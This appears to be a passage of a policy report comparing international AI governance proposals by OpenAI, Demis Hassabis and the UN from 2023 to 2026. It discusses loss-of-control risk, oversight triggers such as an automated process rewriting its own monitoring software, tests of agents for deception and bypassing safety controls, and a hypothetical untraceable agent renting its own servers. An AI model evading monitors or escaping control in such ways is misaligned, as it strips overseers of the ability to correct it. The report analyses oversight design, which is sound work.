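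If they are right, automated research is a reason to slow down but also a way to make a slowdown unnecessary. An international body that restricted all automated research would hold back safety work too. To exempt safety work, it would have to distinguish it from other research. That could be difficult, because a system that is good at finding errors in an alignment experiment is probably good at finding them in any other machine-learning experiment.

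### July: a forum that offers access

Altman had a more specific design by 17 June, when he joined G7 leaders for lunch at their summit in France. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) credits him with the idea of an international forum, potentially led by the United States, to set global standards. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told reporters that "different democratic countries" would work on the standards together, and hoped the standards would help secure continued access to frontier models. Access was a pressing concern because the Trump administration had cut off foreign users from two of Anthropic's models the week before.

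Altman argued publicly for the forum in the Financial Times on 1 July. It would set accepted standards and provide impartial analysis of AI's capabilities and risks. It would also make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Government representatives and independent technical experts would take part. Altman thought the forum could "serve as a governance mechanism over the labs" and guard against commercial pressure to race unsafely. He cited the IAEA as a model, along with aviation safety rules and international financial standards.

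In the passages SiliconANGLE quotes, Altman does not tie the forum to any level of AI capability. He argues for it on the grounds of competition between companies and fair access, which were both already issues in the summer of 2026. He was therefore asking for a milder body than the authority proposed in 2023, but apparently wanted it set up at a much earlier stage.

The offer of access resembles the nuclear bargain, in which a state that breaks the rules can lose the IAEA's help with civilian projects. The AI forum could likewise give cooperative countries frontier models and cut off uncooperative ones. This might work well on a country with no leading developer of its own. It gives the forum much less influence over the laboratories Altman wanted it to govern, such as OpenAI or a Chinese laboratory, because they already have the models they need.

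SiliconANGLE's reporters called enforcement "the open question". They pointed out that an inspector can examine an aircraft or an enrichment plant, but outsiders can barely see into the data centres where companies train frontier models. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urges the G7 to take up the companies' proposal if government and civil society help write the standards and the standards are binding. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, thought a US-led forum would be better than leaving each country to improvise, but wanted a global agency instead, arguing that AI matters too much to leave to a few companies or powerful states.

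### September: two meanings of self-improvement

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress on 9 September for mandatory safety rules based on capability. The rules would cover "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" that build the most capable systems and exempt start-ups and small developers. He also announced support for four Californian bills, some of which OpenAI had previously declined to endorse. He wrote that the company had reconsidered because of a recent jump in what its models could do.

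Lehane said OpenAI would press for compatible international approaches to measuring capabilities and preserving human control, and that these should extend to "determining when and how development should slow or stop". He did not name an international organisation that would decide whether to slow or stop. He said that if developers cannot meet certain "safety bars" without slowing the growth of capability, the bars should come first. Governments would set the bars jointly, but he did not suggest where to set them.

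He was more definite about self-improvement. Fully autonomous RSI, in which AI systems independently drive one generation of AI after another, "is not happening today", and he thought OpenAI should not pursue it until it could do so safely. The company had reported early signs of RSI in June, but the term had a broader meaning then, so the two statements can both be true.

The June blueprint used "RSI" (recursive self-improvement) for any acceleration of AI development by AI. In September, Lehane wrote that AI was already accelerating parts of the research behind the next models, and that agents could do some tasks that take skilled researchers several days. He added, "This is not recursive self-improvement", but called the acceleration evidence of where things were heading.

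OpenAI's June and September definitions of recursive self-improvement give different results for a laboratory where AI agents write the code and run the experiments while people choose which experiments to run. Recursive self-improvement has already begun there under the June definition, but under the September one it has not, and might not until people stop making those choices. Whether a treaty that sent in inspectors "at recursive self-improvement" would cover the laboratory therefore depends on which definition it used. The wider June definition would start oversight while people still direct the work and can correct it. Waiting until the September definition is met risks starting oversight after they have lost that ability.

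### Standards that "would not be licenses"

OpenAI published its most detailed international proposal on 21 September, after talks between the United States and China and two days before Altman was due at the UN Security Council (Curi 2026, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*). According to *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, one of OpenAI's goals is to find "ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop". The company feared that careless recursive self-improvement (RSI) could leave people unable to oversee research they no longer understood.

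Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, describes the machinery. The United States would lead other countries in writing technical standards for frontier models. CAISI and national industry bodies would do much of the work, building on AI safety institutes in ten other countries, including Britain, India, Japan and Kenya. China is not on the list. The standards could cover:

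- how to measure progress relevant to RSI, and how much autonomous research takes place inside an AI company;
- human oversight, including which automated research processes should trigger immediate review by a person;
- how to classify, track and report incidents, with common levels of severity.

The second item contains an actual trigger. For example, a standard might require a person to step in whenever an automated process rewrites the software that monitors it. That event is far more precise than "approaching self-improvement", and a company could detect it on the day it happened. But the company's own staff would conduct the review, and they would not have to tell an inspector unless the incident-reporting rules also applied.

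OpenAI said the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements for AI models". Each government would decide whether and how to write them into its own law, so a country could still base a licence on them. The compulsory CAISI evaluation in OpenAI's own blueprint would be a national rule of this sort.

The argument for such modest standards is that governments might adopt them. OpenAI pointed to aviation and financial stability, where countries share technical standards and keep their own authority. Governments would also need common measurements before setting any international threshold for RSI, because they cannot agree on a level of something they all measure differently. But a developer in a country that never adopts the standards could legally ignore them. Competition would then favour the countries that did not adopt them, which is the problem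 international oversight is supposed to solve.

### Altman at the Security Council

On 23 September, Altman briefed the Security Council at a meeting France convened. In *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Altman spoke after Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, who called for the licensing of frontier AI. Altman said he largely agreed with Bengio, although OpenAI had kept licences out of its international standards two days earlier.

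He saw two main dangers. One was that people could "lose control of the future to AI", as ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quotes him. The other was that AI could concentrate power in too few hands. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, reports that he set two conditions for going ahead:

- No level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or at 0.1%.
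- Companies should not train a model unless they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control.

The first condition is stricter than the second. Suppose a developer estimates a 0.1% chance that its next model will escape human control and cause a catastrophe. The model would fail the first condition, but many people would call 99.9% confidence a strong case and let it pass the second. Taken literally, the first condition would end frontier training, since no test can reduce such an estimate to zero. Altman probably meant it as a refusal to trade a small chance of catastrophe for large benefits, and meant the second condition as the working rule.

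The working rule has an advantage over a capability threshold because nobody has to fix the dangerous level in advance. The case becomes harder to make as the model becomes more capable. A firm training a small translation system could make it in a page, while a firm training a superintelligence might not be able to make a convincing one. The rule also applies before training, when a firm has the least to lose by stopping.

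But the rule's effect depends on who judges the company's case. If the company is the only judge, the rule is just a promise to think carefully. Altman asked for common standards for testing capabilities, assessing risks and keeping human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. Neither Stanciuc nor ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports a proposal for a body that could reject a weak case.

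Altman offered OpenAI's conduct as evidence that it could restrain itself, telling the Council that the company had "unilaterally slowed down in the past" and would do so again. He denied that OpenAI was locked into a race that prevented it from slowing down. ABC News noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models in the week since they first called for pacing the frontier. A company can hold back one model and safely release another, so the releases don't refute Altman, but they show how hard it is for outsiders to tell restraint from ordinary business.

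Altman's worry about concentrated power also fits awkwardly with the July forum. He told the Council that no person, company or country should be able to use the most powerful models to impose its worldview on everyone else. A US-led forum that decides who gets those models would give one country considerable influence over the others. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, warned the same meeting against a "petty us-vs.-them clique" in technology. The US government opposed any new global governance structure, so Altman's plan had no backing from the country he wanted to lead it.

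### November: limits relative to people

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their last proposal of the period on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they gave the same motive for building AI and for limiting it, which is that AI should empower people and leave them in control. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up that control.

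Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes their two principles:

- "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people";
- "progress beyond successive capability thresholds should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place".

Together they describe a series of capability limits. Developers would agree on a limit and stop there until they could show that their safeguards were good enough for the next one. In an accompanying statement quoted by Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Altman wrote that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increased "and as human capabilities grow". OpenAI suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the common measure of progress. The first threshold should depend on whether people can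 still monitor what the models do.

Altman and Brockman argued that limits would still be needed after researchers solved alignment. Even a perfectly aligned AI that was "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", they wrote (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). For example, an aligned system might recommend an economic policy for reasons no economist could follow. The government could only accept or refuse, and refusing would get harder each time the system turned out to have been right. After enough of these decisions, officials would still formally approve policies but would no longer meaningfully govern. The condition for stopping is therefore how far AI has moved beyond human understanding, even if the AI is harmless.

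OpenAI wanted the limits to be shared so that cautious companies would not fall behind. It had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Suppose two laboratories each need three months to make a new model safe to monitor, and only one takes the time. The other reaches customers first and earns the money for its next model. If this keeps happening, the least careful company takes the lead, and its rivals' caution has protected nobody. A common limit would stop both laboratories at the same point. Altman and Pachocki had made a related argument in June, writing that the incentives of commercial and national competition were "hard to escape".

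This is in some tension with what Altman told the Security Council about not being trapped in a race. The most likely way to reconcile them is that a company can pause alone briefly but not for long. Landymore reports that on the day of OpenAI's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model, which fits that reading. A limit on superintelligence might have to last for years, and no company has shown that it would hold back that long while its competitors carried on.

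Shared limits remove the disadvantage of being cautious only if each laboratory can tell that the others have stopped. A laboratory that suspects a rival of training in secret has the same reason to keep going as it had before the agreement. Altman and Brockman gave no value for the first limit, and Constantin notes that they also didn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman and Brockman thought society should decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they addressed their proposal to AI companies and did not explain how society's decision would reach those companies.

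Downes, a Canadian writer on learning and technology, called the post "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". He is close to right if each company judges its own safeguards, since a company could then move up a step just by declaring itself confident. His criticism would be too harsh if an outside body judged them, because a developer would have to satisfy that body before each step.

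## Hassabis: three institutions for the approach to AGI, then a US-led standards body

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and headed Google DeepMind until August 2026. OpenAI's leaders wanted an IAEA-style agency for superintelligence, but Hassabis wanted one earlier, for the approach to AGI. He usually paired it with other institutions. In July 2026 he published a much more detailed plan for an American standards body that would test models before release.

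### From a climate panel to a "technical UN"

Hassabis described an early version of his proposal in a Guardian interview in October 2023, shortly before Britain's AI summit. According to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*, he said the world should take AI risk as seriously as climate change and must not respond as slowly. He wanted to start with a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses research for governments but has no authority over them. He also hoped for an equivalent of the IAEA and an AI safety counterpart to CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory where many countries share the cost of very large machines.

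A panel is the easiest of these bodies to set up because it needs no threshold. It can report on both weak and strong AI, and companies don't have to give it access. But governments founded the IPCC in 1988, so a panel was already advising them during much of the delay on climate change that Hassabis complained about.

By early 2025 his proposal had three parts:

- a joint international research project on AGI, modelled on CERN;
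- an agency like the IAEA to monitor unsafe projects;
- a "technical UN", through which countries would decide how to use AGI.

Hassabis made the CERN and IAEA comparisons in the 2023 interview and added the "technical UN" later. The purpose of the CERN also changed. In 2023 he wanted it for AI safety, whereas *AGI by 2035?* (Ibon, 2025) describes an international hub for research on AGI itself.

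The joint project would simplify the inspectors' work. If the most advanced research took place in one shared laboratory, they would mainly have to find out whether anyone outside it was doing comparable work, which is easier than judging how dangerous each of a dozen commercial models is. But a company with a six-month lead would have to give it up to join, and if the leading companies stayed out, the inspectors would still have to examine commercial models. Hassabis also left open whether the agency would inspect the shared laboratory, which would be running the world's most powerful AI project.

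The "technical UN" would handle questions that no safety test can answer, such as whether governments may use AGI to plan a war. In an April 2025 interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), Hassabis said he wanted countries to decide together because AI systems can spread worldwide no matter where a developer builds them. He wanted international standards for "how these systems get built, what designs and goals we give them" and how people use them. He did not explain how countries would settle disagreements or whether any would have a veto.

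Hassabis had doubts about whether governments would cooperate. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, where the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement, he said of AI rules that "it has to be international". Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) adds that he had no specific recipe for achieving this. In June he called closer cooperation "difficult" in "today's geopolitical context", according to AFP's *International agreement on AI ‘hard to achieve', says Google's AI chief* (2025). When Perrigo asked about Google's abandoned pledge to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use, Hassabis partly blamed "much bigger geopolitical uncertainties".

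### The condition: AGI is close

Hassabis tied international action to how close AGI is, rather than to a date or a test score. He told Axios in Paris that the need for rules grows as AGI approaches. Two months later he told Perrigo that he lost sleep over international cooperation "as we get towards the final steps of AGI".

He was most explicit at Davos in January 2026, when Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would support a pause in building bigger models if every other major AI company agreed to one. He answered, "I think so." He had hoped the field would collaborate scientifically "as we got close to this moment, this threshold moment of AGI arriving", according to Robert Wright's newsletter, quoted in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026).

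The threshold in that answer is the arrival of AGI, but the collaboration has to start earlier, so someone has to estimate how far away AGI is. This cannot be measured directly, and the estimate depends on what counts as AGI and how quickly the forecaster expects progress to continue.

Hassabis has consistently used a strict definition of AGI. He told Perrigo that AGI means having "all the cognitive capabilities humans have". heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* quotes him adding, "And I mean all", and warning against using AGI as a marketing term. His July 2026 essay again defines it as a system with all the brain's cognitive capabilities.

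His test is whether an AI could have come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had in the 1900s. Solving a hard problem that someone else posed would not be enough. In April 2025 he expected AI to "soon" solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematical questions, but thought existing systems could not come up with conjectures as interesting as those.

An inspector would find this test hard to use because models learn from text that already explains relativity. A fair trial would need a model trained only on what people knew before Einstein's discovery. Passing would also show only one extraordinary ability, while the definition requires all of them.

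The word "all" also sets the threshold very high. An AI that designed pathogens better than any virologist but could not invent a new physical theory would fall short of AGI. An agency that waited for AGI would miss such a system, which is a good reason to act when AGI is near instead. But people who define AGI differently will disagree about when it is near. Perrigo mentioned that Sam Altman expected AGI during Donald Trump's presidency. Hassabis replied that the answer depends partly on the definition, which he said some people had watered down for reasons that included raising money.

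### Forecasts from 2023 to 2026

At a conference in May 2023, Hassabis said he saw no reason for progress to slow and thought it might speed up (Fortune, 2023). His later estimates left less time before AGI. Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* records his estimate at Davos in January 2026, and Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) records another he gave after Google's developer conference in May.

| Date | Hassabis's estimate | Years it points to |
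|---|---|---|
| May 2023 (Fortune) | "just a few years, maybe within a decade away" | Up to 2033 |
| April 2025 (Perrigo) | "Maybe we're five to 10 years out" | 2030 to 2035 |
| January 2026 (Digital Watch) | A 50% chance by the end of the decade | Even odds by about 2030 |
| May 2026 (Axios) | Four years, or even sooner | 2030 or earlier |
| July 2026 (his essay) | "probably only a few short years away" | Not given |

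Both estimates include 2030, which is five years from April 2025 and four years from May 2026, so the predicted wait for AGI shortened largely because time passed. But Hassabis also stopped mentioning the later years, up to 2035, and allowed for a date before 2030. Axios attributes this change to growing confidence in the technical path the industry has taken.

A forecast can guide planning, but it makes a poor legal trigger. If a treaty took effect when AGI was "within five years", the April 2025 estimate of five to ten years would have met the condition only at its lower end. Governments would also have to agree on whose forecast to use.

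Hassabis's dates also leave little time to create an agency. If an AI agency took twelve years to create, as the IAEA did, then counting from 2026 it would open in 2038, well after his latest estimates for AGI.

### The essay of 14 July 2026

In a 2026 interview with the investor Harry Stebbings, Hassabis still wanted an international body like the IAEA and thought it should test models for deception, according to *Demis Hassabis*, a summary of the conversation. By June he was also talking about what the United States could do first. At the G7 summit, he and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a US-led coalition, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI*. In a talk at Stanford, he warned of a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories, according to an account published by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) on 18 June.

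On 14 July, Hassabis proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States set up a standards body for frontier AI. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain that the industry funds FINRA and that a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

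Most of the money for the AI body would probably come from industry too. Hassabis thought it would need a large budget to hire first-rate researchers and pay for the computing for large-scale tests. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. He told Axios in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that most board members should be independent, including Turing Award winners (the award is computing's highest prize).

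Hassabis told Axios that recent AI-driven cyber risks were "warning shots". He thought that within 18 months, open-source models that no government controls could have the same abilities and pose graver biological and nuclear threats. He described the US government's sudden freeze on Anthropic's most powerful models in June as "a bit of a wake-up call". Anthropic had spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. He wanted the new body running before the end of the year.

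#### Which models count as frontier

A model would be "Frontier-class" if it reached certain scores on a set of benchmarks. The standards body would choose the benchmarks and scores and update them regularly. The rules could apply to models from any country, whether open or closed, but models with lower scores would be exempt. Any organisation could become a "Frontier Lab" by building a model that qualified, and Hassabis expected the label to carry prestige.

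This is a capability trigger that a tester could apply on a given day. It is easier to use than a trigger based on how close AGI is, because the tester only has to score an existing model.

The weakness is that the threshold would rise as models improve. For example, the body might set it in 2026 at finding 60% of the flaws in a cybersecurity test, a score that only a few closed models reach. By early 2028, the best models might find 95%, and the body might have raised the threshold to 85%. An open model that finds 70% would then be better at hacking than some of the models the body reviewed two years earlier, yet nobody would have to test it. That is close to the danger Hassabis described to Axios.

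Letting the threshold rise makes some sense for cybersecurity, because companies will have used similar models to repair their software in the meantime. It makes less sense for biology, because people cannot be patched against a new pathogen the way software can. A fixed minimum for the most dangerous abilities, alongside the moving threshold, would deal with this, but Hassabis did not propose one.

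#### What the body would test

The body would write the test procedures and work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories on national security. Hassabis wanted scientific tests of what models can do in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields. Testers would examine agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, for deception and attempts to bypass safety controls. They would also check whether developers watermark AI-generated images and keep a model's written reasoning readable to people.

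He suggested updating the tests about every three months at first and replacing any that had become too easy. Developers would help design the early tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that companies could not train their models to do well on them.

#### What is voluntary and what becomes binding

At first, frontier developers would share models voluntarily "up to 30 days before release". Read literally, that is a maximum, so a company could take part by sharing its model only two days before launch. Hassabis would also encourage developers to publish technical details, vet key staff, protect their systems from intruders and spend enough on safety research.

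The review could become compulsory once the test procedure had proved "effective and robust". A frontier model would then have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the US market. Hassabis wrote that this step "could quickly follow", but he gave no deadline and did not say who would decide that the tests were good enough.

Hassabis would therefore make the rules binding based on how reliable the tests are, whereas Altman's 2023 thresholds were based on how powerful the AI was. This is sensible, because a compulsory test that often gives wrong results would block harmless models and certify dangerous ones. But AI might become dangerous before the tests become reliable, and under Hassabis's plan the review would still be voluntary then.

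The body could at least measure its own progress, for example by planting hidden dangerous behaviour in 20 models and asking its testers to find it. There would be a reasonable case for making the review compulsory if they found it in 19 of the models, but not if they found it in only 8. Without a standard like this, a developer that wanted to avoid binding rules could keep arguing that the tests were not ready.

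Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared Hassabis's plan with the proposals of the other two leading executives. Amodei wanted a federal agency, modelled on the aviation regulator, that could block releases from its first day. Altman wanted a US-led international forum. All three proposals aimed their rules only at a small class of very powerful models.

Hassabis also warned of AI systems that recursively improve themselves. But the pre-release review he proposed, like the one in OpenAI's June blueprint, would not cover such systems if a company used them only in-house.

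#### The power to slow development

Hassabis wrote that the framework "could be ratcheted up if the seriousness of the situation demands". One option was "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". He did not say who would make that judgment, what evidence they would need or whether a lab could refuse.

A federally overseen body could still make a slowdown easier. Rivals that privately agree to hold back products may be breaking competition law, and government supervision might give them some protection. Each company would also have one place to check whether the others had slowed down.

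Foreign competition is the harder problem. At Davos, Hassabis said he would support a pause if companies around the world joined it. An American body could keep a Chinese model out of the US market, but it could not stop a Chinese laboratory from training one. If the laboratory published the model's weights, people could download them anyway. According to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action*, it is unclear why China would heed an American standards body. Hassabis called the plan a "starting point" for shared international standards and hoped it would lead other countries to a consensus, but he did not explain how that would happen.

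### The two proposals compared

| Question | CERN, IAEA and "technical UN", 2023 to 2025 | Standards body, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What is the measure? | How close AGI is | Scores on a set of benchmarks |
| At what value? | Not given | Left to the body, which would update it regularly |
| Who judges? | Not stated | The body, working with federal agencies and national laboratories on security |
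| What follows? | Joint research, monitoring of unsafe projects and shared decisions on use | Voluntary review, later a compulsory pass for the US market, and possibly a slowdown |

Unlike the earlier proposal, the July plan assigns someone to set the missing number. It contains much less on how people should use AGI once it exists. Hassabis wrote that technologists should not settle such questions alone and that "every part of society" should take part, but he gave the standards body no role in this and proposed no other institution for it.

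### August and September: the IAEA comparison in private

A week after the essay, *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reported growing support for the idea. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Hassabis gave up his post as DeepMind's chief executive on 5 August. He became DeepMind's chairman and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over running DeepMind. Euronext carried a report that Hassabis had left the post because AGI was close. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told staff that the new role would let Hassabis focus fully on "actively shaping the future of AGI".

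The Wall Street Journal reported the following week that Hassabis had spent part of his last weeks as chief executive discussing a new, independent safety organisation with US officials and the heads of other AI laboratories. According to a Chinese summary of the report, 凤凰网's *美媒：DeepMind CEO卸任前推动成立AI安全机构，已与美财长等讨论* (2026), he had compared the organisation to the IAEA when talking to his peers. Early in the summer he had discussed aspects of the plan with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Michael Kratsios, a senior technology adviser to President Trump. The newspaper cited unnamed people familiar with the talks, and Hassabis did not respond to its request for comment.

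Hassabis publicly compared the body to FINRA and, by this account, privately compared it to the IAEA. Member states fund the IAEA, whereas brokerage firms fund FINRA, which operates in the United States under US law. The reported private remark is too brief to show whether Hassabis meant only that the AI body should be independent and technically expert, or hoped that an American organisation would grow into an international one.

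The plan changed again in September. OpenAI confirmed on the 15th that it was working with other leading developers on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they had first wanted federal supervision, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

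The companies still took FINRA as their model, but their plan no longer included a federal supervisor like the one that can correct FINRA when it is too lenient with the firms that fund it. The plan also no longer had the easiest way to make a test compulsory, since a private association cannot bar a model that fails from the US market. The body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. By late September, the companies had not announced what it could do to a developer that ignored those standards.

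## Guterres and the United Nations: support for an agency without a technical threshold

António Guterres endorsed an IAEA-style agency for AI on 12 June 2023, three weeks after OpenAI's leaders published their proposal. As UN Secretary-General he can suggest new institutions, but governments have to create and pay for them. He argued for international oversight because he thought AI was already dangerous, not because it had reached a particular level of capability or computing power. The experts he appointed to study the question set a condition for creating an agency but gave no way to measure it.

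### "Only member states can create it"

Guterres had called the June press conference to launch a policy brief on online disinformation. Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity*, described the alarm over generative AI as "deafening" and said it was loudest among the technology's developers. He wanted the world to take seriously their warning of a threat comparable to nuclear war. His prepared text proposed an international accord on AI but not an agency.

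Guterres went further in other remarks that day, saying he would be favourable to an AI agency "inspired by what the International Atomic Energy Agency is today", according to the broadcaster VOA. Global News reported that he called the model "very interesting" but added that "only member states can create it, not the Secretariat of the United Nations".

At the same event, he said the world must keep AI from becoming "a monster that nobody will be able to control" (UNifeed, *UN / GUTERRES INFORMATION INTEGRITY*, 2023). He presented loss of control as the outcome to prevent, not as the point at which an agency should start work.

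He developed the idea on 18 July, at the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI, which Britain had convened. Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity. He named three possible models, the IAEA, the climate panel (IPCC) and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets aviation safety standards. Because these bodies do very different jobs, one government could have supported the new entity expecting inspections while another expected a scientific report every few years.

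The entity would help countries benefit from AI, reduce "existing and potential risks", run "internationally-agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance" and gather expertise that governments lacked. Since it would address existing risks, it would have had work from its first day. Guterres mentioned cyberattacks that were already hitting critical infrastructure and UN peacekeeping operations. OpenAI's leaders, by contrast, had wanted to exempt the systems of 2023.

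Guterres also gave the Council three reasons why AI would be hard to govern. Powerful models were already available to the public, people could move AI tools around the world "leaving very little trace", and private companies had a leading role with few parallels in other strategic technologies. The difficulty of tracing AI tools is a particular problem for an agency with a threshold, because inspectors would have to find the models above the threshold before they could inspect them.

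None of Guterres's remarks in June or July named a level of AI at which oversight should begin. He relied on the seriousness of the risk, which he considered already established, and the willingness of states to act. In September 2023, according to The Washington Times (2023), he urged leaders at the General Assembly to quickly consider a global organisation similar to the IAEA.

### The Advisory Body puts enforcement last

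Guterres appointed a High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence on 26 October 2023. Its members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and included Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. Their terms of reference invited them to recommend the "functions, form, and timelines" of a new international agency.

*Governing AI for Humanity*, the interim report that the UN AI Advisory Body released on 21 December 2023, lists seven governance functions in order of "institutional hardness", from scanning the horizon for new risks up to holding states and companies to agreed norms. It also divides the functions into 15 smaller tasks and estimates how long each would take to set up. The last column of the table below assumes that work began when the report was published.

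| Task | Estimated time to set up | Ready, if begun in December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment, horizon scanning, classifying models by risk | 6–12 months | June to December 2024 |
| Setting standards, aligning national policies | 12–24 months | December 2024 to December 2025 |
| Negotiating norms, including treaties | 24–36 months | December 2025 to December 2026 |
| Enforcement, emergency response, monitoring and verification | More than 36 months | After December 2026 |

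The bottom row contains all the powers that distinguish an IAEA-style agency. Emergency response includes "off-switches", which would give an international body more direct control than the IAEA has over a reactor.

The ranking reflects how hard each task is for institutions and doesn't depend on how quickly AI improves. Governments that followed it from the top would reach inspection last, even if AI became dangerous in the first year. But the UN AI Advisory Body didn't insist on that order, and wrote that it could not rule out a need for binding norms and enforcement at the global level.

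One of the quick tasks the members suggested was to place existing and upcoming models on a scale of "untenable, high-level, mid-level, and low to no risks". If testers had agreed on what made a model "untenable", governments could have used the first such model as the threshold at which an agency's powers would begin. The Advisory Body did not link the scale to an agency's powers. It declined to propose any single institution at that stage, preferring to decide first what functions were needed.

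### The condition of September 2024

The United Nations published the Advisory Body's final report, also called *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The members wrote that the case for an agency with monitoring and enforcement powers "has not been made thus far". They had also found little interest among governments in "an expensive new organization". They recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a small AI office inside the UN Secretariat, along with measures on standards, training, funding and data.

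Near the end, they returned to the agency and said when their answer might change. If the risks of AI "become more serious, and more concentrated", they wrote, governments might have to consider a stronger international body, one that could monitor AI, require reports, verify compliance and enforce rules.

The second part of the condition, that risks become more concentrated, is ambiguous. It could mean that most of the danger comes from a few systems, which would make an inspectorate practical because it would have few places to visit, or that a few companies or countries control the technology. If dozens of groups could download a model that helps design pathogens, the risk would be more serious but less concentrated in either sense. The condition would not be met, although the world might need oversight more than before.

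Both parts are also comparisons with no stated baseline. "More serious" presumably means more serious than in September 2024, but the members did not say how serious the risks were then or how large an increase would count. Even if both parts were met, it only "might" become necessary for states "to consider" an institution, and considering one would not commit them to creating it.

A few paragraphs later the members were more specific. They listed three "possible thresholds" for starting a formal process:

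- the prospect that someone will develop AI systems that people cannot control or contain;
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state;
- signs that AI has qualities suggesting the emergence of "superintelligence".

These are capability triggers, in the broad sense that includes events, and none specifies a number. The first sets a very low threshold if "prospect" is read literally. The same body had written in its interim report that the possibility of rogue AI escaping control "cannot be ruled out", so the prospect arguably existed nine months before the members listed it as a future threshold. They probably meant a stronger and more immediate prospect, but a government that opposed an agency could always say the prospect was not yet strong enough.

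The second is the easiest to observe. An AI agent would meet the threshold if it rented its own servers, paid for them with cryptocurrency, and investigators in several countries failed to find its owner after six months. A harmless automated account whose author nobody can identify would also meet it, so someone would still have to decide how much damage an untraceable system must be able to do to qualify.

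On the third, the members wrote that superintelligence "is not present in today's AI systems", but they did not say what signs would lead them to change that answer.

In the United Nations report, the members also argued against waiting. They warned that because AI systems are fast, autonomous and opaque, governments that wait until a danger appears may find that "any response will come too late". They proposed that experts keep watch and that the scientific panel commission research on when an agency might be needed. They wanted "risk thresholds and safety frameworks" to be an early priority for the policy dialogue. Any decision to begin a formal process would "naturally" lie with member states.

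They had doubts about the nuclear model too. They noted that nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide, whereas "weaponization of AI promises to be neither". They still thought the IAEA offered useful lessons in monitoring severe risks. They also drew lessons from aviation, where ICAO's standards have force because countries can deny market access to those who ignore them.

### A panel and a dialogue

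Governments took up the lighter proposals. In September 2024 they adopted the Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. These gave the UN its mandate for further work on AI, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. On 26 August 2025 Guterres welcomed the General Assembly's decision to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (United Nations, *Secretary-General Welcomes UNGA Decision to Establish New Mechanisms Promoting International Cooperation*, 2025).

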